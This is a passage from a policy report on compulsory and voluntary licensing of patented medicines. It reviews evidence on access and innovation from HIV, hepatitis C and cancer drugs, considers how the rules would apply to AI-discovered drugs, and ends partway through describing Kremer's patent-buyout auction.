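The Thai records suggest that how far prices fell and whether the drugs arrived depended largely on how many suppliers were ready. The cancer drugs also had fewer patients, so the records can't isolate the effect of supply. But the pattern fits the experience of other countries. By 2008, according to 't Hoen and colleagues, generics, mostly from India, made up 95% of donor-funded HIV drugs by volume.

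Countries could sometimes buy generic versions of patented drugs without any licence if a supplier was willing to sell them. The same researchers found 26 cases in which a government told a supplier of HIV drugs that no relevant patent existed in its territory. This was true in only four cases. In the other 22, the country bought generics despite a registered patent and without a compulsory licence. Patent holders evidently tolerated many such purchases during the HIV epidemic, but a generic maker could not count on the same tolerance for a profitable cancer drug.

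A compulsory licence matters much more where the patent holder enforces its rights. Colombia's new price for dolutegravir was so low because generic factories already existed, but Colombia could not buy from them until it had the licence.

Generic drugs can also be slow to arrive after a licence is issued. In Thailand, generic efavirenz arrived one month after the licence, lopinavir/ritonavir after 12 months and clopidogrel after 20. Yamabhai and colleagues blame the delays to clopidogrel and the cancer drugs mainly on patent holders' threats to sue and on political instability, including a new government's call to reconsider the licences.

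A health ministry can therefore expect the largest and fastest price cut when several approved makers already sell the drug elsewhere and only the patent keeps them out. If no generic exists, a company must also be willing to develop one, win approval and build up production for what may be a small market. Rentosertib would be in that position if it were launched under patent in India and the other main generic-producing countries. The results of a licence for it would probably be closer to those of Thailand's docetaxel licence than its efavirenz licence.

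## Do compulsory licences discourage invention?

A compulsory licence can only help patients if a company has already developed the drug. Drug companies argue that licences make them less willing to develop drugs, and the invented drug shows why. Its ten years of monopoly profits are worth about $1.6 billion on the day sales begin. Suppose investors see an even chance that governments throughout its market will license it from that day, at a royalty of 4% of the generic price. The royalties would be worth only about $28 million, so the expected reward falls to about $800 million. If the drug would cost $1 billion to bring to market, the risk of licensing means it is no longer worth developing.

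The expectation of compulsory licences might deter investors even if no government ever issued one. Epstein and Kieff (2011) describe the view that patents encourage invention only if inventors can predict that courts will enforce them. But governments find it hard to promise not to issue licences, because once a drug exists, licensing it helps patients and does the country little harm, and the same will be true of the next drug. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the best policy after an invention differs from the best policy before it. Baten, Bianchi and Moser point out in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015) that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used patents as an example of the problem in 1977. The damage would also be hard to see, since nobody can count the patients who would have taken a drug that was never developed.

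Companies also often argue that they need the profits from old drugs to pay for research on new ones. The economist David Friedman rejects this argument in his essay *Compulsory Licensing: A Confusion of Arguments*. If new research looks profitable, he writes, investors will pay for it whatever happened to the company's last drug. If it looks unprofitable, even a company with plenty of cash will put the money elsewhere. On this view, a compulsory licence on an existing patent reduces research only if it leads companies to expect licences on future drugs. Friedman assumes that companies can always raise money for a promising project, which may not be true of a small AI drug company. But he is right that a surprise licence on an old patent is a weak test of whether compulsory licensing discourages invention, and most of the evidence comes from such licences.

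### German chemical patents after the First World War

A week before the First World War ended in November 1918, the US Congress authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 to 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed many of them to American companies. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied 727 of the licensed patents, which fell into 336 of 7,248 narrow subclasses of chemistry. They compared how many patents American inventors obtained between 1875 and 1939 in these subclasses and in the others.

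Patenting by Americans rose by about 20% more in the licensed subclasses than in others. This figure measures invention in the country that received the licences. The largest effects appeared six to nine years after most of the licences, apparently because American companies had to learn how to make the products first. For example, the German company BASF had left critical information about the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, out of its patent application, and American companies took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

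American companies chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked this by looking at French inventors, who could not use the licences, and found no similar rise in their patenting. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimated increase fell to 8% and was not statistically significant when Moser and Voena assigned each patent only to its main subclass, although each additional licence still had a clear effect.

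The objection concerns the companies that lose their exclusive rights. Baten and colleagues studied the effect on them using 79,591 chemical patents granted in Germany on applications from 1900 to 1930. In fields where the United States had licensed at least one German patent, German inventors applied for an average of 10.8 patents per field per year up to 1918 and 16.5 afterwards. In other fields, the average rose only from 5.1 to 5.5. After allowing for changes in patenting by foreigners, the researchers attribute about three extra patents per field per year to the licences, an increase of 28%.

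More patents do not necessarily mean more research, since companies also file patents to obstruct rivals. Germany charged high and rising annual fees to keep a patent in force, so the researchers separately counted patents renewed for at least five years, which increased by 17%. The 50 firms whose patents the United States had licensed also patented more in the affected fields than other German firms did.

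Competition may explain this result. New firms entered the licensed fields and produced 39% of German patents there after 1918, and the increase was largest where a few companies had dominated before. An established company that could no longer rely on its old products had a reason to invent new ones. But in azo dyes, the field with the most licences, German patenting fell from 28.8 to 24.2 patents a year, probably because wartime factories had left the industry with too much capacity.

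The German companies also had little reason to expect another confiscation. They kept their German patents and soon resumed patenting in the United States. Baten and colleagues conclude that compulsory licences can promote invention if governments can credibly limit them to exceptional emergencies. They warn that companies expecting repeated licences might invest less.

### The Bell Labs patents

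In 1956, the American telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. These made up 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, and many came from Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. It compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technology class that had earlier received the same number of citations.

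From 1955 to 1960, citations by other companies were 17% higher than they would have been without the settlement. The increase was 32% for young, small companies and individual inventors, but only 6% for everyone else. Three large companies that already had licensing agreements with Bell, and a fourth that shared a patent pool with it, showed no increase, so a general boom in the same technologies probably doesn't explain the rise. The published version (Watzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes the increase as lasting but confined to industries outside telecommunications. In telecommunications, Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so a rival with a free licence had almost no potential customers.

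Bell itself built less on the licensed patents. The working paper's estimates imply that Bell's own citations to them fell by about a third, but these had been so few that total citations still rose. Bell's overall patenting kept growing, but this is weak evidence about drug companies. Regulators let Bell earn a set return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. The settlement also let it charge for patents issued after the cut-off date, at rates similar to those it had charged before.

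Bell could expect a licence, because in 1954 it had offered to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. By early 1955, its pending patents were taking longer to issue than comparable ones from other companies. Watzinger and colleagues interpret this as deliberate delay, since Bell could still charge royalties on any patent issued after the cut-off date.

Evidence from electronics may also be a poor guide to medicine. *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* (Scherer, 2006) cites studies in which patents played a surprisingly minor role in established corporations' decisions to invest in research. Patents matter more for chemicals and drugs, which competitors can often copy once they know the molecule. The German evidence is closer to medicine in this respect.

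### Drug companies that expected a licence

In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Colleen Chien studied six compulsory licences on drug patents in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. She compared the owners' patenting and other research activity before and after each licence and found no uniform decline, though six cases provide only suggestive evidence. Friedman raised a further objection after hearing a talk about six similar cases, most of them licences that American drug companies had accepted as a condition of a merger. Four covered existing patents. Only two applied to future patents, and in one of those the company seemed to have stopped research in the field.

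Canada had a compulsory licensing policy that every drug company could expect to face. From 1969, a generic maker could obtain a licence to import almost any patented medicine, normally for a royalty of 4% of its own selling price. The Eastman Commission, a government inquiry, estimated in 1985 that licensed copies had saved Canadians about C$211 million in 1983. Parliament restricted the policy in 1987 and abolished it in 1993.

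In return for the 1987 restrictions, the originator companies promised to spend more on research in Canada. Their spending there rose from about 6% of sales in 1988 to nearly 12% in 1995, but by 2014 it had fallen below 5%, although Canada had not brought the licences back. These figures cover only research in Canada, so they do not show whether the companies did more or less research worldwide. Canada accounts for only about 2% of world drug sales, so the policy could not have changed the global reward for a new drug much, and its results do not show that the United States could do the same without harm.

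The most worrying evidence concerns HIV. Baik, Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *The Impact of Weakened Patent Rights on Innovation*, ask whether drug companies cut their research after South Africa's medicines law of 1997 and Brazil's threats made compulsory licences more likely. They compare the number of HIV drugs in development with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other diseases chosen to match the HIV figures up to mid-1997. They estimate that the threat reduced the number of HIV drugs in development by an average of 138 from mid-1997 to 2006, or 47% of the number in July 1997. For drugs in phase 2 or 3 trials, the reduction was 42, or 61%.

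These percentages can be misleading. The total fell by about a fifth, from what must have been about 290 in July 1997 to 232 at the end of the period. Most of the gap arose because the comparison group grew to 446. The number of HIV drugs in phase 2 or 3 trials rose from about 70 to 102, while the comparison group reached 175.

Cancer makes up more than 80% of the comparison group for all drugs. Leaving out one category, "unspecified cancer", makes the estimated effect negligible until the early 2000s. The result for later trials changes less when any one disease is left out, but cancer still makes up more than two thirds of that comparison group. The estimated effects may simply reflect fast growth in cancer research.

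The success of combination treatment from 1996 could also explain a slowdown in HIV research, because it made it harder for a new drug to improve on existing ones. Baik and colleagues argue that this would have caused a gradual decline, not a break in mid-1997, and that it should have affected early research more than late trials. But the gap they find widens gradually over nine years, which is also what a slow scientific change would produce. The study gives some reason to fear that threats reduce research, but its estimate of 47% is not reliable.

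| Case | Whose invention the evidence measures | Did the owners expect a licence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents licensed in the US (Moser and Voena) | Inventors in the licensing country | No | About 20% more patents |
| The same licences (Baten and colleagues) | Inventors in the owners' country, including the owners | No | 28% more patents |
| Bell Labs (Watzinger and colleagues) | Mainly other companies building on the patents | From 1954 | 17% more citations by others, fewer by Bell |
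| Six US drug licences (Chien) | The owners | In some cases | No uniform decline |
| Canada, 1969–1993 | The owners, within Canada | Yes | Research spending rose after the 1987 restrictions, then fell |
| HIV drugs after 1997 (Baik and colleagues) | All companies developing HIV drugs | They had reason to fear one | Fewer drugs than in the comparison group, but the estimate is fragile |

The clear gains in the table all come from licences on inventions that already existed. They are good evidence that an occasional licence doesn't stop research and that other inventors can benefit from it, but they cannot show that companies would keep investing if they expected a licence on every successful drug in their main markets.

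### Why licences in poor countries cost inventors little

A licence reduces the incentive to invent only as far as it reduces expected profit, and drug companies earn little of their profit in poor countries. *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, 2006) estimates the profits at stake for quinolones, a group of antibiotics that Indian companies could copy freely before India's patent law changed in 2005. It uses data on prices and sales to estimate how Indian buyers would respond if patents forced the local versions off the market.

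They put the loss to India at about $305 million a year. About $50 million of this was lost profit for Indian companies, and consumers bore the rest. Foreign companies would have gained only about $20 million a year, so each extra dollar of their profit would have cost Indian consumers roughly $13. These figures come from a simulation for one group of drugs, not from data on what happened after India changed its law. Part of the loss comes from having fewer products to choose from, and Moser and Voena note that it would be much smaller if compulsory licences kept the local versions on sale.

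Suppose that 3% of the invented drug's expected profit comes from countries that are certain to license it. The $1.6 billion reward would fall by less than $50 million, which would stop development only if the project was barely worthwhile to begin with. The effect of such a loss across the whole industry depends on how strongly research responds to market size, and Baik and colleagues cite two very different estimates. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found that a market 1% larger attracts 4% more new drugs, which would make even a 3% loss important. Dubois and colleagues (2015) found that each additional new drug requires $2.5 billion in additional revenue, which implies a much weaker response.

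This reasoning fails for diseases found mainly in poor countries. A company that develops a drug for sleeping sickness has no rich market to sell to, so a compulsory licence in the affected countries could remove nearly all its profit. But even with a patent, companies may not find such drugs worth developing. According to Baik and colleagues, Kyle and McGahan (2012) found that stronger patents under TRIPS increased research in wealthy countries but had no effect on drugs for diseases of the poor. They suggest that companies may have feared compulsory licences, but the patients' low incomes could explain the result just as well.

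Licences in rich countries could also cause large losses. If countries that supply half of the hypothetical drug's profit licensed it at launch, its owner would lose almost $800 million, as much as in the example at the start of this section. A licence in a poor country could cause a similar loss if it lowered prices elsewhere, either because traders resold the cheap copies there or because richer governments demanded the same price.

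The economist Jean Lanjouw proposed a way to separate these cases. For diseases common everywhere, such as cancer and heart disease, a company would have to choose between patent protection in rich countries and protection in poor ones. Almost every company would choose the rich countries, so generic makers could supply the poor ones. For diseases found mainly in poor countries, companies could have patents everywhere.

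### Late launches

A company can also respond to a country's weak patent protection by launching a drug there late or not at all. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman studied the launch of 642 new drugs in 76 countries from 1983 to 2002. Drugs generally reached a country sooner if it offered longer and broader patent protection, and later if it regulated prices. The pattern mostly remained when they compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as wealth, do not seem to be the only cause.

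The study is about patent laws and price controls in general. Companies may view a country with strong patents that issues one licence in ten years quite differently from a country with no drug patents at all. Abbott withdrew seven applications in Thailand, which shows that a single dispute can deter a company, but Abbott was also warning other governments.

A lower price can leave patients better off even if it delays the drug. Suppose the drug's patent has ten years left, and a country can have the drug now at $550 or later at $100. Patients gain $101.25 million a year at the high price and $405 million at the low one. Over the ten years, they are better off with the low price unless the delay exceeds seven and a half years. If the country also counts the developer's profit, for example because the developer is a domestic company, the longest worthwhile delay falls to two and a half years.

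Those limits measure benefit by what patients would pay, so they give too little weight to people who die while waiting. They also hold only if a generic maker can supply the drug once the delay is over. If the originator never applies for approval in a country, that country's regulator may have no local file to compare a copy with. A government that expects to use compulsory licences can reduce this risk by letting generic makers rely on approvals and trial data from abroad.

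### A licence aimed at AI discoveries

Unlike the confiscation of 1918, a law that made AI-discovered drugs easier to license would apply mainly to drugs that did not yet exist, and investors could read it before paying for the research. It would therefore create the expectation of compulsory licensing that Baten and colleagues warn about, but only for drugs discovered by AI.

Companies might then avoid that method even where it worked better. Suppose AI would save $100 million in finding the invented drug, but a licence from the first day of sales would cost the owner about $1.5 billion in expected profit. If using AI made such a licence about 6.7 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would cancel the saving. With any larger increase, the company would do better to use slower methods, or to use AI and not disclose it.

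Companies could usually keep quiet about AI's part in an invention, since patent offices rarely ask about it. They already have a reason to emphasise their chemists' work, because a patent needs a human inventor, and special licensing terms for AI discoveries would give them another. Takeda, for example, might stop crediting AI for zasocitinib. Bell seems to have delayed its patents to keep charging royalties of only a few per cent, and a drug company would have far more at stake.

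A government could require companies to disclose their use of AI and punish those that lied. Officials would have to check the disclosures against laboratory records and software logs, and decide whether a person or the AI had the important idea. Companies could respond by keeping fewer records or by adding human steps that served no scientific purpose. Other researchers would then learn less about which AI methods work. Freilich and Rai's proposal that AI companies publish their computational tests would be much harder to carry out if publication made a compulsory licence more likely.

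A government can pay lower royalties on drugs that were cheap to develop without a special rule for AI. It could take development costs into account for every drug, however the company found it. The usual grounds for a licence, such as a high price or an unused patent, can also apply whether or not the company used AI.

The Bell evidence is most encouraging for AI when it comes to unused patents. Bell held thousands of patents in industries where it sold nothing, and small companies built on them once they were free to do so. An AI company with more compounds than it can afford to test is in a similar position, and would lose little if someone else developed the ones it had set aside. A rule allowing licences on any compound left undeveloped for a fixed number of years would cover many of these patents, and the owner could not avoid it by hiding how it found the compound.

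## Can access be secured by voluntary licences instead?

Voluntary licences avoid most of the harm that compulsory ones might do to research, because a company that chooses to license a drug has no reason to hide how it found the drug or to delay its launch. But the company also chooses which countries get the cheap version.

### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

Unitaid, an international health funder, set up the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010 to widen access to HIV drugs. The pool expanded to cover hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 2015. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) describes how it licenses drugs to generic makers. The pool consults the World Health Organization and other experts, lists the drugs it most wants and approaches their patent holders. If a company agrees, it licenses its patents to the pool, which then invites generic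 makers to apply for sublicences. The pool grants these to applicants that seem able to develop the drug, get it approved and deliver it.

Each licence names up to 131 countries where the generic makers may sell and requires the makers to meet strict quality standards. More than 60% of the licences carry no royalty. In about 30%, the generic makers pay the patent holder a royalty, typically 5% of net sales. In the rest, the pool passes the royalty on to local HIV organisations.

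If such a licence covered the invented drug's whole market at a 5% royalty, a course would cost about $105 and roughly 895,000 people a year would buy it. A compulsory licence with a 4% royalty would give almost the same result. The two tools therefore differ much more in the countries they cover than in price.

Patent pools are common in electronics, where companies join because they need one another's patents. A drug company gets no such benefit, but a pool takes over most of the work of negotiating and policing a licence with each generic maker. In a small, poor market, that work can cost the company more than the licence brings in. The company also gets credit for helping.

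According to *TRIPS to Where?* (Mermelstein and Stevens, 2021), the pool's agreements usually cover 90 to 100 countries, including all of sub-Saharan Africa. A country's inclusion depends mainly on its income, earlier licences and what the company will accept, rather than on its medical needs. Licences have left out Thailand and Malaysia despite their high rates of HIV or hepatitis C. South Africa is also a middle-income country, but companies often include it because so many people there have HIV.

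### What the pool has changed

Voluntary licensing is hard to study because companies normally keep their licences confidential. Galasso and Schankerman obtained records of licences both inside and outside the pool. Their data cover 173 products in 129 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2018, and include only cases in which a patent was in force. They used difference-in-differences to compare drugs that entered the pool for a given country with drugs that did not.

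A drug's entry into the pool raised its chance of being licensed to at least one generic maker by 66 percentage points. The average chance for drugs outside the pool was 13%. Licensing had not been rising in the two years before a drug entered, so the drugs that entered were probably not just ones that companies were about to license anyway.

The pool might still have chosen the drugs that generic makers wanted most. To check, Galasso and Schankerman looked only at the 83 products on the list that the pool drew up in 2010. The pool opened talks on all of them, but fewer than half joined. Galasso and Schankerman compared those that joined with those that did not and found an effect of 60 points, almost as large as before. They also compared countries just above and just below the income level at which companies tend to refuse licences, and again found a large effect.

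A licence allows a generic maker to sell a drug, but the maker may still not launch it. The researchers had sales data for 32 of the countries, most of them middle-income and none in sub-Saharan Africa. In those 32 countries, the pool made a licence more than seven times as likely, but it raised the chance that a licensed generic maker launched the drug by only 40%.

The main reason is that the pool's licences cover countries as a bundle. Suppose a generic maker expects, after paying for approval, to earn $500,000 in one country and lose $50,000 in its smaller neighbour. Because the pool offers no narrower licence, the company takes the licence for both countries but launches only in the first. Patients in the second country then have a licensed supplier but no drug. Original makers also became less active in a country once their drug was in the pool, which cancelled some of the gain.

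Even so, the pool seems to be worth its cost. In a presentation of the study, Galasso and Schankerman (2022) estimate the benefit from 2010 to 2018 at about $27 million, compared with operating costs of about $23 million from 2010 to 2015. They call the benefit figure an extreme lower bound because it leaves out many of the pool's countries, including all the poorest. In the published version, Galasso and Schankerman (2024) also report that sales volumes rose, though by much less than licensing did.

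From 2014, Gilead and Bristol-Myers Squibb licensed new hepatitis C drugs that cure most patients. In *Effect of voluntary licences for hepatitis C medicines on access to treatment*, Simmons, Cooke and Miraldo compared 19 countries covered by the licences with 16 that were not, using data from 2004 to 2016. After allowing for other differences between the countries, they estimate that the licences led to treatment for an extra 53.6 people a year per 1,000 diagnosed (95% confidence interval about 26 to 82).

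That is a large gain for a programme in its first years, but the study ends about two years after the licences began. It also measures treatment among people already diagnosed. Most people with hepatitis C do not know they have it, and a cheaper drug cannot help them until they are tested.

### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, Gilead's twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, is the most important current test of voluntary licensing. It prevented 96% to 100% of infections in large trials. Gilead charges $28,000 a year for it in the United States, according to a Médecins Sans Frontières statement in allAfrica's *AIDS 2026* (2026).

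In October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, Gilead granted six generic makers royalty-free licences for 120 countries. It dealt with them directly rather than through the pool. A year later, Unitaid, the Gates Foundation and other funders announced agreements with two of those makers, Dr. Reddy's and Hetero, to sell the drug for $40 per person per year.

The first doses of generic lenacapavir reached Zambia in November 2026, and deliveries were due in Uganda within days and in Zimbabwe in early 2027, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). That was only a year after Gilead's own version arrived in sub-Saharan Africa. Affordable generics of the first HIV combination treatments took about five years to arrive, and much longer in many countries.

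Generics matter for supply as well as price. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far greater than Gilead's supply. Money is also short. In 2025 the United States and the Global Fund planned to reach up to two million people with lenacapavir over three years. At the generic price, injections for two million people would cost $80 million a year, which is modest for such large donors, but they must also pay for testing, clinics and staff. Donors pledged only $11.34 billion of the $18 billion the Global Fund sought for its next three years.

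A shortage of starter tablets could hold up the whole programme. People starting lenacapavir take two tablets with their first injections and two more the next day, so that the drug reaches a protective level quickly. Since each person needs the tablets only once, generic makers have little reason to produce them. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) describes a meeting in November at which one manufacturer said it would not make the tablets because it assumed that others would. Another was still months from applying for approval. Gilead replied that supply was now up to its licensees. The campaign group warns that in 2027 countries could have warehouses full of cheap injections and no way to start new patients on them.

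The licence also leaves out much of Latin America. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) lists 14 excluded countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Peru and Colombia. The first four hosted trials of the drug, but their health services may be unable to afford it. Médecins Sans Frontières wants Gilead to offer the $40 price in every low- and middle-income country, and says that Gilead refuses to sell it the drug directly.

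In September 2026, Gilead agreed to supply the region through the Pan American Health Organization, but the announcement gave no price, quantity or delivery date. Brazil has been negotiating separately over the price and a possible transfer of technology. Gilead rejected an offer from Brazil in July, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Farmacêutica recusa oferta do Brasil por injeção semestral contra HIV* (2026). Prange de Oliveira reported in *HIV-Prophylaxe in Brasilien* (2026) that the drug was still unavailable in Brazil in early November except through a study.

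The argument for letting companies exclude countries like these is that Brazil can pay more than Zambia, and that Gilead might not have licensed 120 countries so early if it had expected to give up every middle-income market too. This justifies charging Brazil more than $40, but not leaving Brazilians without the drug while the two sides negotiate.

An excluded country could issue a compulsory licence and buy from existing generic makers, if their own licences allow them to sell to it. The pool's licences typically let generic makers sell outside the agreed countries wherever this infringes no patent, which helps a country that has overridden the patent. The pool's executives told Galasso and Schankerman that licences granted directly by companies may be stricter. The lenacapavir licences were granted directly by a company, so a government should read them before relying on an Indian supplier.

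### Cancer and chronic disease

Companies license far fewer drugs for cancer and chronic diseases, mainly because they would give up more money. Most people who needed HIV drugs in the 1990s and 2000s lived in countries where the companies sold almost nothing. Cancer, diabetes and asthma, however, are common everywhere, and in a country such as Indonesia or Egypt a minority of patients can pay close to the European price. A company that licenses the whole country loses those customers. It may also worry that the licence will push down its prices in richer markets.

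Generic makers, too, are less keen on cancer drugs. There is no equivalent of the Global Fund to place large, regular orders for them. Many work only in patients with a particular mutation, so a health system needs laboratories and specialists before it can use them. Many of the newest are antibodies, which are harder to copy than pills.

The exception is nilotinib, a Novartis pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, which imatinib also treats. Novartis licensed it to the Medicines Patent Pool in October 2022. The pool's *Nilotinib Licence* describes this as the first time a company had licensed a patented cancer medicine through a public health body. The licence includes seven middle-income countries where patents were pending or in force: Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Tunisia. Generic makers pay a royalty.

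Nilotinib was an easy drug for Novartis to license to the Medicines Patent Pool. It is a pill for a fairly rare cancer, and its main patent, which dated from 2003, was due to expire the year after the licence was signed. The licence shows that a company will accept the pool's terms for a cancer drug, but not that companies will do so for a new and profitable one.

The leading AI-discovered candidates look more like cancer drugs than HIV drugs in this respect. Takeda hopes to sell $3 billion to $6 billion of zasocitinib a year. If middle-income countries accounted for a tenth of that, licensing the drug in all of them would put $300 million to $600 million of yearly sales at risk. Takeda might license it for the poorest countries, where it expects few sales, but a psoriasis pill would have to compete with vaccines and malaria drugs for funding there.

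### Does the threat of a compulsory licence help?

In eight recorded cases, governments dropped an attempt at compulsory licensing after the company offered a voluntary licence. Ellen 't Hoen, director of Medicines Law & Policy, argues in the group's *Legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access to medicines* that a public campaign for a compulsory licence can be enough to bring prices down. The timing of some offers supports her. In August 2017, while Malaysia was considering government use of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, Gilead added the country to its voluntary licence. Malaysia still went ahead with government use the next month.

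The example of the invented drug suggests why companies more often respond with a discount. If a country provides 3% of the drug's profit, or about $6.1 million a year, a voluntary licence at 5% would bring the owner roughly $134,000 instead, and a compulsory one at 4% about $108,000. If the company considered only this income, it would grant a voluntary licence only if it thought a compulsory one was more than 99% likely.

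A price cut suits the company much better than a voluntary licence. If it expected a 50% chance of a compulsory licence, it could expect to earn about $3.1 million a year by doing nothing. It could earn the same amount for certain by lowering its price from $550 to about $235, and 70% more patients would get the drug. This fits the record, in which 14 threats ended in discounts. A company might still prefer to license if it feared that a compulsory licence would encourage other countries to issue their own, or if it wanted to control where the copies went.

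Voluntary licences can also affect whether governments issue compulsory ones. Mermelstein and Stevens report critics' concern that companies use voluntary licences to improve their image and to discourage governments from overriding patents. Excluded countries may also find fewer allies for a campaign once the poorest countries have their generics. But a voluntary licence also creates approved suppliers from which an excluded country could buy. MSF Access advises countries left out of hepatitis C licences to issue compulsory ones if they need to, and Colombia later issued one for dolutegravir.

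### Terms agreed before the discovery

A company is most willing to promise access before it knows whether it has a valuable drug. If the owner of the hypothetical drug gave up the profit from countries that provide 3% of the total, the promise would cost it about $48 million on the day sales begin. Before the first trial in people, when a typical drug has about a 6% chance of success, the same promise has an expected cost of less than $3 million. Whoever provides money, data or computing at that stage can ask for the promise in return.

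Some charitable funders already attach access conditions to their research money. The Gates Foundation, for example, requires its grantees to make the resulting products available at an affordable price in developing countries. Governments have been more hesitant. In 1989 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to require reasonable prices in its research agreements with companies, but it dropped the rule in 1995, saying that it drove partners away. The number of agreements then rose, partly because of a new, simpler type for sharing research materials.

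In January 2025 the NIH adopted a milder policy, which took effect later that year. A company that licenses certain inventions from the NIH's own laboratories must submit a plan for getting the product to patients. The company chooses the measures, which could include lower prices or licences for poorer countries, and the NIH does not set a price. The policy does not apply to grants for universities and other outside institutions, which receive more than 80% of the agency's budget. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets the government require further licences for inventions made with those grants in some circumstances. By the end of 2025 no agency had used this power to lower the price of a drug.

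Chile may do more through legislation. On 9 June 2026 its Congress passed a bill on technology and knowledge transfer, which Medicines Law & Policy praises for its commitments to transparency and socially responsible licensing. Socially responsible licensing usually means that a university or institute writes public access into its contracts with companies.

**Data.** AI systems learn from biological data that many countries have supplied, often without being paid. In 2024 the members of the UN biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund to share some of the resulting profits. Large companies that benefit from genetic sequence data should pay in 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The listed sectors include pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and AI services that use such data, so a company that searches DNA databases for new enzymes could be covered. If the invented drug were its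 maker's only product, the maker's contribution would be about $2 million a year based on profits or $250,000 based on revenue.

But the payments are voluntary, and by the end of 2025 companies had contributed very little. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has not joined the convention. The money goes to conservation and to indigenous peoples and local communities, so it would not make drugs cheaper.

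The World Health Organization's members are negotiating a stricter exchange for data on dangerous pathogens. Under the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Members have not finished the annex that is meant to contain the details. They asked for more time in 2026 and then resumed the talks. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until members adopt the annex.

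Proof is difficult under both schemes because nobody can tell from a finished drug which sequences its designers' AI system learned from. Database operators can ask users to accept terms before downloading, but many of the most useful collections are already free for anyone to copy.

Subsidised computing is easier to control, because the owner of a supercomputer knows who is using it. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to give researchers access to AI systems, federal scientific data and the Department of Energy's supercomputers. His order requires officials to write clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells the resulting inventions, including those from "AI-directed experiments". It mentions trade secrets and commercialisation but sets no terms on price or access. The department could add such terms to its agreements with companies, for example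 by requiring them to license any drug found with its supercomputers to a patent pool.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. In the proposal's example, the company would owe nothing until its yearly profit exceeded 0.1% of the world's economic output, which is now more than $100 billion. It would then give away 1% of profits above that level, with higher rates at higher profit levels. The profits from one successful drug would fall far short of the threshold, and no leading AI company appears to have signed such a promise.

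| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIH access-planning policy | In effect since 2025 | Companies that license certain inventions from NIH laboratories |
| Genesis Mission order | Signed in November 2025 | Federal officials, who must write ownership and licensing policies |
| Chile's technology transfer bill | Passed by Congress in June 2026 | The institutions it covers, once in force |
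| Pathogen data annex | Under negotiation in 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Cali Fund | Open since February 2025 | Nobody, since payments are voluntary |
| Windfall Clause | A proposal from 2020 | Only a company that signs it |

An AI laboratory could act without waiting for any of these. If it negotiates a royalty with a drug company, as OpenAI has suggested, it can put access terms in the same contract. A 5% royalty on the invented drug would bring the laboratory $12.4 million a year. It could give up half of that if the developer agreed to license the drug for the countries that provide 3% of the developer's profit. The developer would save about $6.2 million in royalties and give up $6.1 million in profit, so it would lose nothing by accepting.

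The laboratory would then be paying for the access, and its investors might object. A developer could also go to a competitor that didn't ask for such terms, so the laboratory's bargaining power depends on having a better system than its rivals. The wording also matters, because a promise to make "reasonable efforts" would be hard to enforce ten years later, after the drug had changed hands. A stronger clause would name the countries, require the owner to offer the pool a licence within a year of the first approval, and bind any later buyer of the patent. It would also cover everything patients need to start treatment, which for lenacapavir would have included the four tablets.

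## How would a government price a patent it wants to buy?

In July 1839, the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and let anyone use it. Louis Daguerre had first tried and failed to sell the instructions, either to one buyer for 200,000 francs or to at least 100 subscribers for 1,000 francs each. François Arago, a politician and member of the Academy of Sciences, argued that France should pay Daguerre and give the invention to the world. The government granted Daguerre a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner 4,000, with half those amounts for their widows.

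Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the chemistry and the lenses. Kremer thinks free access probably helped, but he also warns that a free invention can crowd out a better one that is still under patent. An English rival, William Fox Talbot, patented a different process and charged high fees for it, and photographers abandoned it. About twenty years later, photography returned to Talbot's idea of making prints from negatives.

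The daguerreotype's price was set through politics, and prices set that way can also be bad for the inventor. In 1802, South Carolina agreed to pay Eli Whitney $50,000 for the rights to his cotton gin, a small fraction of what the machine was worth to the state. A year later it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid and had Whitney arrested, though the legislature reversed this in 1804. Kremer concludes that governments are more likely to underpay for a finished invention than to waste money on a useless one. He therefore looked for a way to set the price without letting officials choose it, while leaving the owner free to refuse.

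### Kremer's auction

His proposal has five steps:

1. A patent's owner asks the government to hold an auction and covers the administrative costs.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
3. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, multiplies it by a fixed markup and offers that amount to the owner.
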